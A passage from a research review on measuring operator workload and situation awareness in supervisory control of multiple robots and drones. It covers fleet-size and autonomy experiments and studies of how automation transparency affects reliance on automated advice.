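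Researchers developed the most common version, the detection response task, for drivers. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, describe the standard procedure:

1. A light, vibration or sound occurs every three to five seconds.
2. The driver presses a button attached to a finger as soon as they notice it.
3. A response counts as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal.
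4. Researchers compare reaction times and hit rates with and without the extra task that they want to assess, such as using a navigation system.

If drivers respond more slowly and miss more signals while using a device, it is taking up more of their attention. Researchers could run the same comparison on robot operators, first with two robots and then with four.

Average reaction time and hit rate need to be read together. Suppose an operator responds to four signals in 500 milliseconds each and to a fifth in 3,000. The fifth response is too late to count, so the average reaction time stays at 500 milliseconds, and only the hit rate, which falls to 80%, reflects the delay.

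Results also depend on the choice of signal. An operator with attention to spare may still miss a light because they are looking at another screen. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment*, a study of an infantry squad leader's work, used a vibration on the forearm to keep the probe from interfering with what people had to see and hear. Vibration would suit someone who supervises robots by watching several video feeds. People also respond faster to louder sounds, up to a point, so reaction times from studies that use different signals are hard to compare.

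Responding to the probe is an extra task. Stojmenova and Sodnik asked people to drive at a constant speed in a simulator. When they also had to respond to signals, their average speed hardly changed but their acceleration varied more, whether the signal was a light, a vibration or a sound. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, considers the interference minimal, especially outside the laboratory. A researcher studying robot operators can check for interference by running some sessions without the probe.

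Both overload and underload slow people's responses, which is a more serious problem for supervisory control. Biondi and colleagues found slower responses when drivers used partial automation on real roads, and took this as a sign of low workload and fading vigilance. Other researchers found the same pattern and concluded that monitoring the automation had increased the drivers' workload. Reaction time alone cannot show which explanation is right. This matters because an overloaded robot supervisor needs fewer tasks, while an underloaded one may need more. Biondi recommends adding other measures, such as ratings or brain activity.

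### Testing what the operator understands

A fast reaction to a probe does not show that an operator understands the situation. The probe calls for the same button press whatever the robots are doing, so it does not test the reorienting and deciding that an intervention requires. An operator who has not noticed a stuck robot may respond to the probe faster than one who is busy freeing it, because the first operator has more attention to spare.

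Researchers can test an operator's understanding directly by freezing a simulation and asking questions. In the best-known method of this kind, Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks about the situation at that moment. The questions can cover all three levels of situation awareness. A robot supervisor might have to say which robot has stopped, why it has stopped and which one will run out of battery first. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulation's record.

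Freezing the task works only in simulations, because a real robot on a slope can't be paused. It also tests what operators remember while the displays are blank, so a supervisor who knows where to find the battery levels but has not memorised them would score badly despite being able to act correctly. Repeated questions about batteries may also teach operators to watch the batteries.

In an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, the displays stay visible and researchers time how long the operator takes to answer a question. This comes closer to measuring the effort of building situation awareness. However, the operator learns from the question what to look for, whereas during a mission they would have to notice for themselves that something needed attention.

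Workload ratings cannot replace tests of situation awareness. In the studies Hart surveyed, perceived workload and situation awareness correlated positively in some, negatively in others and not at all in the rest. An operator may report low workload because the display makes the situation clear or because they have stopped following the robots.

### Pupils, heart and brain

Physiological measures can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator, but many things besides workload affect them. Pupil size, which some researchers have used to make robots adapt to their operators, also changes with light, so switching from a dark tunnel image to a bright map could look like a change in workload. Physical activity and emotional stress affect heart measures, and movement can distort the signal from electrodes that record brain activity. Researchers usually compare each person's readings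 with their own resting readings, but people also differ in which measure responds most to mental demands.

Combining sensors does not necessarily give a reliable measure of workload. Matthews and colleagues cite a study in which readings from five kinds of sensor were largely independent of one another and of perceived workload. In four simulation studies they describe, including some with unmanned ground and air vehicles, every increase in task demands raised perceived workload and changed at least one physiological measure, but the pattern of changes differed between types of work. Heart rate variability, which researchers expect to fall under load, sometimes rose. A system calibrated on drone operators could therefore misjudge the workload of people who supervise ground robots.

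### What perceived workload adds to performance

Researchers need workload ratings as well as measures of how often operators intervene correctly and in time. The main reason is that extra effort can hide how close an operator is to failing, and real failures may be too rare to reveal this before it matters. Hart argues that designers need to know about workload as well as performance, because performing well on a difficult task may put unacceptable strain on the operator. Matthews and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that ratings have helped to identify dangerous levels of demand and to predict whether an operator can take on extra tasks.

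Workload ratings can warn of a drop in performance only if they rise first, and they do not always do so. When students watched for pairs of digits, their accuracy collapsed but their ratings barely changed. Ratings can also fall without a drop in response time, as they did in a study with a lunar robotic arm.

Researchers call this dissociation, and it has several common causes besides extra effort and the number of simultaneous tasks. People may change the task to suit themselves. Matthews and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which people drove considerably faster when the lanes were wider, yet reported less effort. A supervisor could similarly park two of six robots, report a comfortable workload and get less done. Very easy and very hard tasks also cause dissociation, because performance stays near its highest or lowest level while workload continues to change.

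Hart notes that people can find watching for rare signals very demanding, even though this monotonous task looks easy from outside. On enjoyable, absorbing tasks that resemble video games, workload and performance sometimes rise together.

Failing at a task can also make it seem more demanding (Babaei and colleagues). NASA-TLX partly builds in this link, because operators rate their own performance on one of its six scales. An operator may report higher workload because they lost a robot, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that overload caused the loss.

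In the studies that Matthews and colleagues compiled, people's ratings of their own performance tracked their actual performance better than the overall workload score did. People who rated their own performance as poor did reliably worse on seven of the ten measures, compared with four for overall workload. Ratings of effort were related to performance only in tests of sustained attention, where people who reported more effort did somewhat better. For the simulated ground robot, the correlation between poor self-ratings and actual results was −0.23 for spotting changes and only −0.12 for spotting threats. Robot operators who think they are doing well may therefore be wrong, and designers should rely on measured results when they can get them.

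Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from workload ratings. After surveying 550 studies, Hart judged that the questionnaire reliably detected important differences between tasks. Babaei and colleagues tested it alongside another workload questionnaire in a computer task and found little evidence that the two agreed or that they detected the differences of interest. Matthews and colleagues suggest using a rating to predict whatever it has been shown to predict, without assuming that it measures a single underlying quantity called workload.

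When two interfaces for a robot team lead to equally reliable interventions, workload ratings from the same people under the same conditions are a good reason to prefer one of them. If the ratings improve but the interventions do not, the designer has made the work more pleasant, which may matter over a long shift, but has not shown that human control has become more reliable.

### Predicting the ratings

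Questionnaires interrupt the work or come after it, so researchers have tried to predict the answers. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson did this using logged interactions from a NASA simulation of drone deliveries. They assumed that several operators would share a large fleet, but in each trial one pilot supervised 12 drones. When a no-fly zone appeared, the pilot had to reroute the two or four drones it affected. The data came from ten pilots, who each completed four trials of about 15 minutes and filled in NASA-TLX after each one.

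Chandarana and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each rating would be above or below the median. It was right 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for temporal demand and 64% for frustration, where guessing would be right about half the time. Ratings of physical demand and performance varied too little for the model to use. For all four scales, the best model used, among other inputs, the time a pilot took to send the first new route, which includes the seconds spent reorienting to the problem.

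These accuracies probably overstate how well the method would work with new operators. For each scale, Chandarana and colleagues tried every combination of seven inputs, with nine ways of dividing the data, and reported the most accurate result. They divided the data at random, so trials from the same pilot could appear in both training and testing. Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots spoke their commands to a researcher, who carried them out, so the pilots did only part of the work.

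Chandarana and colleagues hope to use such models in real time, so that an operator whose workload becomes critical can hand some drones to a colleague. But a rating above the median is not necessarily critical, because half the ratings would be above it even if every trial were easy. A system that already logs how long the operator takes to send a new route could act on that delay directly, since it is part of the intervention time. The predicted rating would be worth adding only if it gave an earlier or more accurate warning than the delay does.

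In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict workload ratings before anyone had done the task. They asked 162 people to draft emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Each task had an ordinary version and two harder ones. The model did best when it took on the role of a human user and carried out the task itself. Its estimates then correlated with people's average ratings at up to 0.834, in the chatbot task.

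That correlation covers all six scales at once, so a model could score quite well just by rating computer work as mentally but not physically demanding. The model's estimates were also far from people's ratings. For the ordinary version of the chatbot task, people gave an average raw score of 46, while the model estimated 17. Kuo and colleagues reduced such gaps by recalibrating the estimates against human ratings, which a designer would not have for a new kind of task.

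The simulated users correctly rated both harder versions as more demanding than the ordinary one in all three tasks, but they put the two harder versions in the wrong order for the emails and the website. On the website, people found confusing labels and hidden information more demanding than extra steps and constraints, with raw scores of 33 and 26. The model estimated 25 and 31. A designer who relied on the model's estimates would have fixed the wrong problem first. Kuo and colleagues repeated the email test with two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, and found the same reversal. They advise caution in using simulated users to compare different designs and do not propose that simulations replace studies of people.

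None of the three tasks involved robots or urgent decisions. Simulated users might help find obvious problems in a robot interface before the first trial with operators. But even a perfect forecast of the ratings would not show whether an operator could rescue a robot in time.

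## Experiments that vary the number of robots and their autonomy

Researchers can test how extra robots affect an operator by enlarging the fleet. They can test how autonomy helps by comparing robots that steer themselves with robots that the operator steers. Both comparisons are confounded, because a larger fleet usually has more ground to cover and more kinds of work to do, and a robot that steers itself may steer better than a beginner with a joystick.

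### More drones for one operator

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020) had five aerospace students search for wildfires with simulated drones, starting with three and later using more than six. The students had to find and track fires, keep the search area covered, and manage each drone's fuel, navigation and radio link. After three ten-minute phases, they rated their workload and situation awareness for each. Average workload rose from 2.9 to 5.9, then 7.8, while rated awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2, then 4.0.

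Every student went through the phases in the same order, so the number of drones, the size of the search area and the time already spent working rose together. The index of brain activity that Planke and colleagues used to measure workload also rose from phase to phase. But during five minutes of rest after the mission, it was still about as high as in the second phase. Planke and colleagues suspect that the students did not rest properly. Part of the rise may instead have come from fatigue rather than the number of drones.

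The students also left more chores undone with each phase, such as refuelling a drone or restoring its radio link. However, this measure adds up points across the whole fleet, so it would rise with more drones even if the students neglected each one no more than before. Mouse clicks increased from the first phase to the second, but not significantly from the second to the third. The students may already have been working as fast as they could, although with only five of them the study could easily have missed a small further increase.

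Students sometimes failed to take over a drone that needed direct control because they were busy with another task, had overlooked the drone, or assumed that the automation would solve the problem. They could save effort by commanding drones in groups, but some kept managing them one by one and said the automation was not transparent or reliable enough to trust. This fits the idea that both the robots' abilities and the operator's beliefs about the robots limit fan-out.

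*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) tested experienced military operators in a simulated control room. In the first of four studies, five operators only monitored the drones' health, such as the engine and radio link. With a paper checklist and one drone's readings on screen at a time, they needed five minutes to check each drone and could not imagine handling more than five. Once the screen showed all the drones together and marked abnormal readings, the operators noticed faults in about five seconds and did as well with ten drones as with five. A version with a single status icon for each drone on a map let them supervise 15 to 17 drones.

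Porat and colleagues next added graphs of how each reading had changed over time, which helped operators find the cause of a fault. The average time to find a cause had been 13 minutes, and with the graphs it took less than five minutes in 95% of cases. But operators spent more attention on finding causes, and the number of drones they could supervise fell to ten. The higher figure therefore describes people who noticed faults quickly but took a long time to explain them. The same five operators tried every version, with at least a month between versions, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

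Controlling drones was much harder than monitoring their health. In the second study, ten operators followed a vehicle through a city, either with one drone or with a linked pair in which the second drone positioned itself by the first. They kept the vehicle locked on camera 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with the single drone. Without being told to, operators often set one of the pair's cameras to a wide view and the other to a close-up. They then tried three drones, one guarding a building, one following a suspicious vehicle and one scanning a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended.

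Porat and colleagues conclude that one experienced operator cannot control more than three drones, but the number of drones alone does not explain their results. In the third study, single operators again had three drones, but the work centred on one building, and they had extra tools, such as a command that made a camera revisit a list of points. They missed only about 3% of the vehicles that entered or left. Three views of one place are probably easier to follow than three unrelated jobs, and a formula based on the number of robots does not account for this difference. With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth.

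One person can control more vehicles when more of the work is automated. Porat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one person controlled four or five vehicles when the computer needed approval before acting, and eight to 12 when it acted unless the person objected. They warn that the experiments differed in too many ways for an exact comparison. A larger fleet may not be worth having, however. In a simulation of a similar urban area that they cite, the first two drones made the most difference, and any beyond the fourth added almost nothing.

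### Two people sharing robots

When a fleet is too large for one person, two people can divide the robots between them or share them all. Queueing theory favours sharing, because in a divided fleet one operator may have nothing to do while the other's robots wait. Under the simple model used earlier, with 30-second interactions and operators who are busy 70% of the time, a robot in a divided fleet waits 70 seconds on average. If the two operators serve a single queue, the formula becomes:

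average wait = interaction time × utilisation² / (1 − utilisation²)

This reduces the wait to 29 seconds.

*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, tested 24 pairs of people, with 24 simulated robots for each pair. Half the pairs shared all 24 robots, and in the other half each person took 12. The robots explored a disaster site by themselves while the people watched the camera pictures for victims and marked each one on a map. Every pair completed three 25-minute sessions. Sharing the robots made no significant difference to the number of victims that pairs found, missed or marked wrongly.

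The queueing model probably predicted too large a benefit because it assumes that operators know at once which robots need them. In this experiment, operators first had to spot a victim in one of many small pictures, and sharing the robots doubled the number of pictures each operator had to watch. In the divided teams, victims were on camera for an average of 103 seconds before someone marked them. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which marking a victim took about 35 seconds once the operator had selected the robot. If the participants in this experiment were about as quick, most of the delay came before anyone selected the right robot.

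People who shared the robots reported somewhat lower workload, mainly because they rated effort and frustration lower. The busier partner in each pair benefited most. Partners who shared also differed more in how many victims they found, so Gao and colleagues think the stronger partner took over some of the weaker one's work. The overall difference in workload was only just significant (p = 0.042). The effect size shows that the test treated 144 ratings as independent, although 48 people had given three each, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An earlier comparison that Gao and colleagues cite also found slightly lower workload with sharing and no significant difference in performance.

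Sharing also took more coordination. Pairs that shared a fleet talked for an average of 178 seconds per session, compared with 53 seconds for the others. Among these pairs that shared, those who talked more made fewer errors, perhaps because they corrected each other's marks.

Gao and colleagues also tried telling operators when to switch robots. In one session, the computer suggested a switch after 30 seconds with the same robot, and in another it forced a switch after 35 seconds. In the divided teams, the average delay before someone marked a victim was 88 seconds with suggestions and 129 with forced switches, compared with 103 without either. They suggest that forced switches interrupted operators' work, and that operators then needed time to regain situation awareness. Neither method changed how many victims people found.

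Additional operators can also interfere with each other's work. In Porat and colleagues' third study, two operators with two drones missed about as many vehicles as one operator with two drones. But the pair reported 15% of vehicles more than once, compared with 5% for the single operator, and took ten minutes to settle into the mission instead of six. The pair found the work calm to the point of boredom, while single operators found it challenging but manageable. Three operators with three drones missed fewer vehicles than one operator, about 1% compared with 3%, even though only the single operator had the extra tools. However, the three operators reported a quarter of the vehicles more than once.

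Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, tested whether partners need to be in the same place. Eight pairs worked in a simulated nuclear plant, with one person flying a drone and the other driving a ground robot. They had to shut off a radiation source and bring a dummy to safety. With the same shared display, pairs who sat together finished in 293 seconds on average, compared with 352 for pairs who worked apart. They also had fewer collisions per mission (0.9 versus 3.0) and a lower average NASA-TLX workload score (38.2 versus 57.7).

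In a third condition, partners sat together but each saw only their own robot's camera. Their workload score of 42.0 did not differ significantly from the score with a shared display, but they took 385 seconds and answered only 69% of the questions about the situation correctly. Pairs who worked apart with a shared display answered 80% correctly and finished sooner, although they reported a much higher workload. Kenan and colleagues did not test that last difference statistically, but choosing between the two arrangements by workload ratings alone would have meant picking the slower one.

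### Steering a robot or letting it steer itself

*Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission*, by Chen, Drexler and colleagues, describes a US Army experiment from 2008 in which 64 students took a simulated ground robot on reconnaissance missions of up to 20 minutes. Each student steered the robot by joystick in two missions and let it follow a planned route in two others. In one mission of each kind, software helped to find targets at checkpoints. Some students also had to listen for their call sign on the radio, watch a set of gauges, or do both. Four times per mission, the screen went black and a question tested the student's situation awareness.

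Students reported more workload when they steered the robot. Their NASA-TLX scores, averaged across the four groups, were about 59 with teleoperation and 51 with the self-driving robot. Their situation awareness was also poorer while steering, which Chen, Drexler and colleagues attributed to having less attention for the surroundings. But the students identified the same share of targets at the checkpoints either way, about 87%.

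The software that helped find targets was useful mainly to people who were already busy. Students who also had to listen to the radio identified about 90% of the targets with the software and 82% without it. Those with no radio task identified 86% with it and 89% without it. Someone who tests an aid only on operators with no other task might therefore wrongly conclude that it is useless.

In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people collected moon rocks with a simulated arm in virtual reality. In one version they moved the arm with a joystick. In the other they looked at a rock and pressed a button to confirm, and the arm picked it up. They then chose where to put it in the same way. In most trials they also had to answer spoken messages, such as a low-oxygen warning, every 8 to 15 seconds.

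With the more autonomous arm, the average time per rock fell from 48 seconds to 18, and the average NASA-TLX score fell from 32.5 to 18.3. He and colleagues detected no difference in how accurately or quickly people answered the messages. When the target area was small, the arm placed 87.5% of rocks correctly, compared with 93.8% for people using a joystick. The simulator gave the arm the exact position of every rock, which a camera on the moon could not do. Participants rated each version only once, after all 12 trials, so the workload scores depend on memory.

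Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, based their task on sheepdog handling. In virtual reality, 24 people tried to drive a simulated flock of 25 into a pen within 90 seconds. They could not command the flock directly, but it moved away from a helper robot that they controlled. They either steered this robot with a joystick or told it to circle left or right, drive the flock forward, or stop.

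With commands, people penned about 20 of the flock on average, twice as many as with the joystick. Their workload ratings fell from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale, a drop of about 11 points out of 100. The commands reduced the skill people needed as well as their effort, because the helper determined its own position behind the flock. Still, ten of the 24 preferred the joystick, one because they liked being in control at all times. Yadav and colleagues also asked about the ideal controls, and 14 people wanted a combination of the two.

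*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a real two-armed robot that drilled into a concrete plate in a laboratory. Ten novices either controlled every movement through a virtual reality headset or shared control with the robot. Under shared control, the person chose the spot, brought the drill close and withdrew it afterwards, while the robot aligned the drill and made the hole. Sharing control raised the success rate from 53% to 82% of attempts and lowered the average NASA-TLX workload score from 61.7 to 32.9. The paper reports no significance test for the workload scores, but the difference is more than three times the standard deviation in either condition, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

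However, people who steered the drill failed nearly half the time, and failing may have raised some of their workload ratings. The Army experiment is more convincing because students reported less workload with the self-driving robot even though they found no more targets with it.

| Study | People | Workload when steering | Workload with more autonomy | Result on the main task | Result on another task |
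|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Drexler and colleagues | 64 | 59 | 51 | No difference in targets found | No overall difference in threats spotted on the way |
| He and colleagues | 16 | 32.5 | 18.3 | Faster, but less exact in small areas | No detectable difference in answering messages |
| Yadav and colleagues | 24 | 11.87 (21-point scale) | 9.66 (21-point scale) | Twice as many of the flock penned | No other task |
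| Chen, Xu and colleagues | 10 | 61.7 | 32.9 | 82% success instead of 53% | No other task |

### Does the freed attention reach other robots?

None of these four experiments can answer this directly, because each participant controlled only one robot. Two of them included other tasks, but autonomy did not clearly improve performance on those tasks in either experiment. In the Army experiment, students also had to spot threats between checkpoints, which tested how much attention they had left for their surroundings. Students who had described themselves as poor at controlling their attention were better at spotting threats when the robot drove itself, while those who had described themselves as good at it did better when they steered. Chen, Drexler and colleagues did not include the radio and gauge tasks in their performance measures, so they would have missed any improvement on those tasks.

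With the lunar arm, people answered nearly all the messages correctly in both versions, which left little room for improvement. Autonomy helped with the arm's work instead. Having to respond to warnings while placing rocks in a large area slowed the placement by 20% with the joystick and by 7% with the autonomous arm. Eye tracking showed that when people no longer had to steer, they spent 8% of the time watching the gripper instead of 32%, and 39% watching the platform where the rocks would go instead of 20%, so much of the visual attention that autonomy freed went to checking the same robot's work.

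The operator's free time also came in short intervals. The lunar arm needed about 7 seconds to pick up a rock and 12 to place it, including the time the operator took to choose. The drilling robot handed control back to the operator to withdraw the drill from each hole, and the whole job took 39 seconds. An operator with a second robot would have had only a few seconds to turn to it, work out what it needed and return to the first. Autonomy of this kind can make the work much more comfortable but hardly lengthens neglect time, so a large fall in workload ratings is not evidence that the operator could take on another robot.

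In Porat and colleagues' fourth study, a ground robot drove slowly along a border fence while operators looked out for obstacles in its path and hazards on the fence. When one person drove and another watched, they identified hazards on the fence in 3 seconds on average and missed 2%. One person doing both jobs took 9 seconds and missed 5%. One person who only watched, but followed cameras from five robots, took 4.5 seconds and missed 3%.

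Watching five robots was thus easier than driving and watching one. This suggests that operators can attend to other robots if they no longer have to drive at all. However, only three people took part in the two single-operator conditions, and they did not have to rescue a stuck robot. The result shows that people could notice hazards across five robots, which is only the first part of an intervention.

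Complete autonomy would give the operator longer stretches to attend to other robots, but it can also make the demand on the operator less predictable. Chen, Xu and colleagues also had their robot drill by itself, using a fixed program. It succeeded in 96% of attempts in good conditions, but in only 33% when three quarters of the target area was hidden from its camera. With the same area hidden, a robot and an operator working together still succeeded in 73% of attempts.

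Suppose one operator looks after several such robots and redoes each failed hole with the shared controls, which takes 39 seconds. Even if every retry worked, the operator would spend an average of 1.5 seconds per hole in good conditions and 26 seconds when the targets were mostly hidden. Dust or a change of light could affect all the robots at once, so an operator who had been nearly idle might face 17 times as much work within minutes. A company that chose its fleet size in good conditions would then have far too many robots for one operator.

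Most participants were students or other novices, who may find steering harder than professionals do and so gain more from autonomy. Porat and colleagues recruited experienced operators instead, but had only three to ten in each condition. The sessions were also short, from 90 seconds to about an hour, and often eventful. The fence patrol included about 100 obstacles, hazards and faults in an hour, so operators rarely had time to stop paying attention.

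Real robots may run for days before a serious fault occurs. The Army experiment was the largest of the comparisons between steering and autonomy, but its 64 students spent a combined total of at most 85 hours with the robot. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours would probably not have occurred in that time.

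## Experiments on displays that make the situation easier to grasp

A better display does not take over any of the operators' work, as autonomy does, but it can help them grasp the situation faster. It can show what a robot is trying to do and why, direct attention to the robot that needs help, bring scattered data together in one view, or predict what will happen next. Most of the experiments test displays that show a machine's goals and reasons. They usually measure how well people use the machine's advice, which is only part of what operators must do to rescue a robot in time.

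### The three levels of transparency

Transparency is the display of an automated system's goals, reasons and expected results to its operator. The usual guide for designers is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and others published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, explains that the model draws on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Each level of transparency includes the information from the levels below it:

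- Level 1 covers the robot's goals and current actions.
- Level 2 adds the reasons for them.
- Level 3 adds the results that the robot's software expects.

A level 1 display for an underground robot might show that the robot is heading for the left-hand tunnel. Level 2 would add that rubble blocks the right-hand tunnel, and level 3 that the robot is expected to finish the search in six minutes with a fifth of its battery left. Displays can convey this kind of information with symbols instead of sentences. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes experiments that used a numbered icon on the map for the next waypoint and a red box beside a clock for an expected loss of time.

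Early results were mixed. Bhaskara found five studies that had varied the level of transparency. Showing a machine's reasoning generally improved people's performance without affecting their response time or workload, but adding more information sometimes made performance worse. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when the display included reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also showed how uncertain they were.

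### A test with 131 students

Much of the later evidence comes from a group at the University of Western Australia, whose participants choose between uninhabited vehicles with the help of an automated aid. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each made 200 such choices.

For each mission, a map showed two vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to pick the better one. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could spot them. The importance of each measure changed from mission to mission, and route conditions such as rain altered the figures. The aid recommended one vehicle, and the student accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. The advice was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, the aid had missed a route condition or miscalculated its effect.

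In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid had given to each measure. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each measure, bar graphs of the calculation, and symbols for the conditions the aid had considered. A student could find a mistake by comparing the graphs with the map. Some graphs contained mistakes too small to change the right answer, so finding a mistake did not always mean that the advice was wrong.

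With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster and trusted the aid more. They also reported slightly less workload (about a fifth of a standard deviation). But they rejected wrong advice no more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid overall.

For 67 of the students, the display also stated the aid's confidence in each recommendation. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. This gave no overall benefit in accuracy, speed or workload, although the students did use the information. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, and they took longer to decide. The two labels were about equally common, so their effects cancelled out.

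The percentages help to explain this result, because even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than wrong. The label alone was therefore never a good reason to reject advice. It could help only by prompting students to check more carefully, but seeing it did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow bad advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy.

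Confidence labels may also be more useful to busy people. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that graded warnings improved performance in earlier studies where participants had another task at the same time, as a robot supervisor usually does.

### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

An aid can be right or wrong, and so can the person using it, so researchers score the two cases separately:

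hit rate = correct advice accepted / all correct advice

correct-rejection rate = wrong advice rejected / all wrong advice

Suppose an operator makes 100 decisions with an aid that is right 75 times. The table compares three hypothetical displays with a baseline in which the operator accepts all of the aid's advice.

| Case | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | Correct decisions | Bad plans accepted |
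|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 60 of 75 (80%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 75 | 10 |
| Transparent display | 69 of 75 (92%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 84 | 10 |
| Persuasive display | 72 of 75 (96%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 85 | 12 |
| Accepting everything | 75 of 75 (100%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | 75 | 25 |

The transparent display raises the number of correct decisions from 75 to 84, but the operator still accepts ten bad plans. With the persuasive display, the operator makes the most correct decisions but accepts two more bad plans. If the penalty is one point for rejecting a good plan and ten for accepting a bad one, the total is 115 points with the plain display, 106 with the transparent display and 123 with the persuasive display.

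Rejecting a valid warning can also be worse than accepting a false one. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that a drone pilot who ignores a valid warning of jamming may lose the aircraft, while one who believes a false warning only abandons a mission unnecessarily. In that case, a display that made pilots more inclined to accept warnings could be worth having.

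Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also calculated how well students could tell good advice from bad (sensitivity) and how far they leaned towards agreeing (bias). The standard formulas are:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(1 − correct-rejection rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(1 − correct-rejection rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and a more negative bias means a stronger lean towards agreeing. In the invented example, the transparent display raises sensitivity from 1.09 to 1.66 and moves bias from −0.29 to −0.58. The operator is better at telling good advice from bad but also agrees more readily, and the two changes cancel out for bad advice. If sensitivity improved by the same amount and bias did not change, the hit rate would be about 87% and the correct-rejection rate about 70%. The operator would then catch about 18 of the 25 bad plans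 instead of 15, and lose about four good ones.

The students' results showed the same pattern, with higher sensitivity, a stronger tendency to agree and no improvement in catching bad advice. Reporting only overall accuracy or sensitivity would have hidden the problem.

### Evidence that people check less

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite two earlier studies from their own group that found the same tendency to agree with advice, and a 2021 study by Bhaskara and others in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

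*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how much people checked an automated aid's advice. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but doing so slightly reduced their pay. They checked more on high-risk decisions and rejected more of the wrong advice. When the aid was more transparent, they used the calculator less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions, but their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit because people saved effort without losing accuracy. That is reasonable while the advice stays as good as it was in the experiment, but if it got worse, people who had stopped checking would probably be slow to notice.

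*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the recommendation itself discourages checking. In the study, 142 students did the vehicle task in one block with recommendations and in another without. Those who saw the aid's calculations also had to judge whether the information on the display was accurate. With a recommendation, students chose faster and more accurately, but they were worse at recognising inaccurate information. Withholding recommendations is not a simple remedy, because showing the calculations alone made decisions faster but not significantly more accurate.

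The more reliable an automated aid is, the less transparency seems to help people catch its mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied how often the aid was right. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, transparency helped people reject wrong advice from an unreliable aid but not from a reliable one. A robot that a company trusts to run with little supervision is more like the reliable aid.

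Two attempts to make people use the information more carefully did not work. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let participants choose when to see the fuller display, on the theory that they would read it more closely if they had asked for it. Participants chose it for 41% of missions, mainly those that seemed difficult, and were no more accurate than when they had no choice. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people whose trust in the aid was inappropriate got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not improve their accuracy either.

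The benefit of transparency also varies between experiments. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that the fuller display made decisions faster but not more accurate. When they combined their group's studies, however, more transparency improved accuracy, shortened decisions and reduced workload. The combined result is more convincing than any single experiment, but it comes from one laboratory and one kind of task. Students compared two vehicles and then found out whether they had been right, which real supervisors often don't.

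People who watch drones can be misled in a similar way. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants watched missions in which drones explained their decisions on screen. They understood 62.5% of the mission's status correctly when the drones decided correctly, but only 23% when the drones made a mistake. Five experts also accepted a wrong decision and believed there was a person in the scene. The study concludes that explanations made automation bias worse. However, the percentages compare right decisions with wrong ones, so on their own they do not show how much of the misunderstanding came from the explanations.

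### Explanations take time to read

A supervisor may have only seconds to decide, so it matters whether transparency still helps under time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. The more transparent display improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm caused by time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process the extra information.

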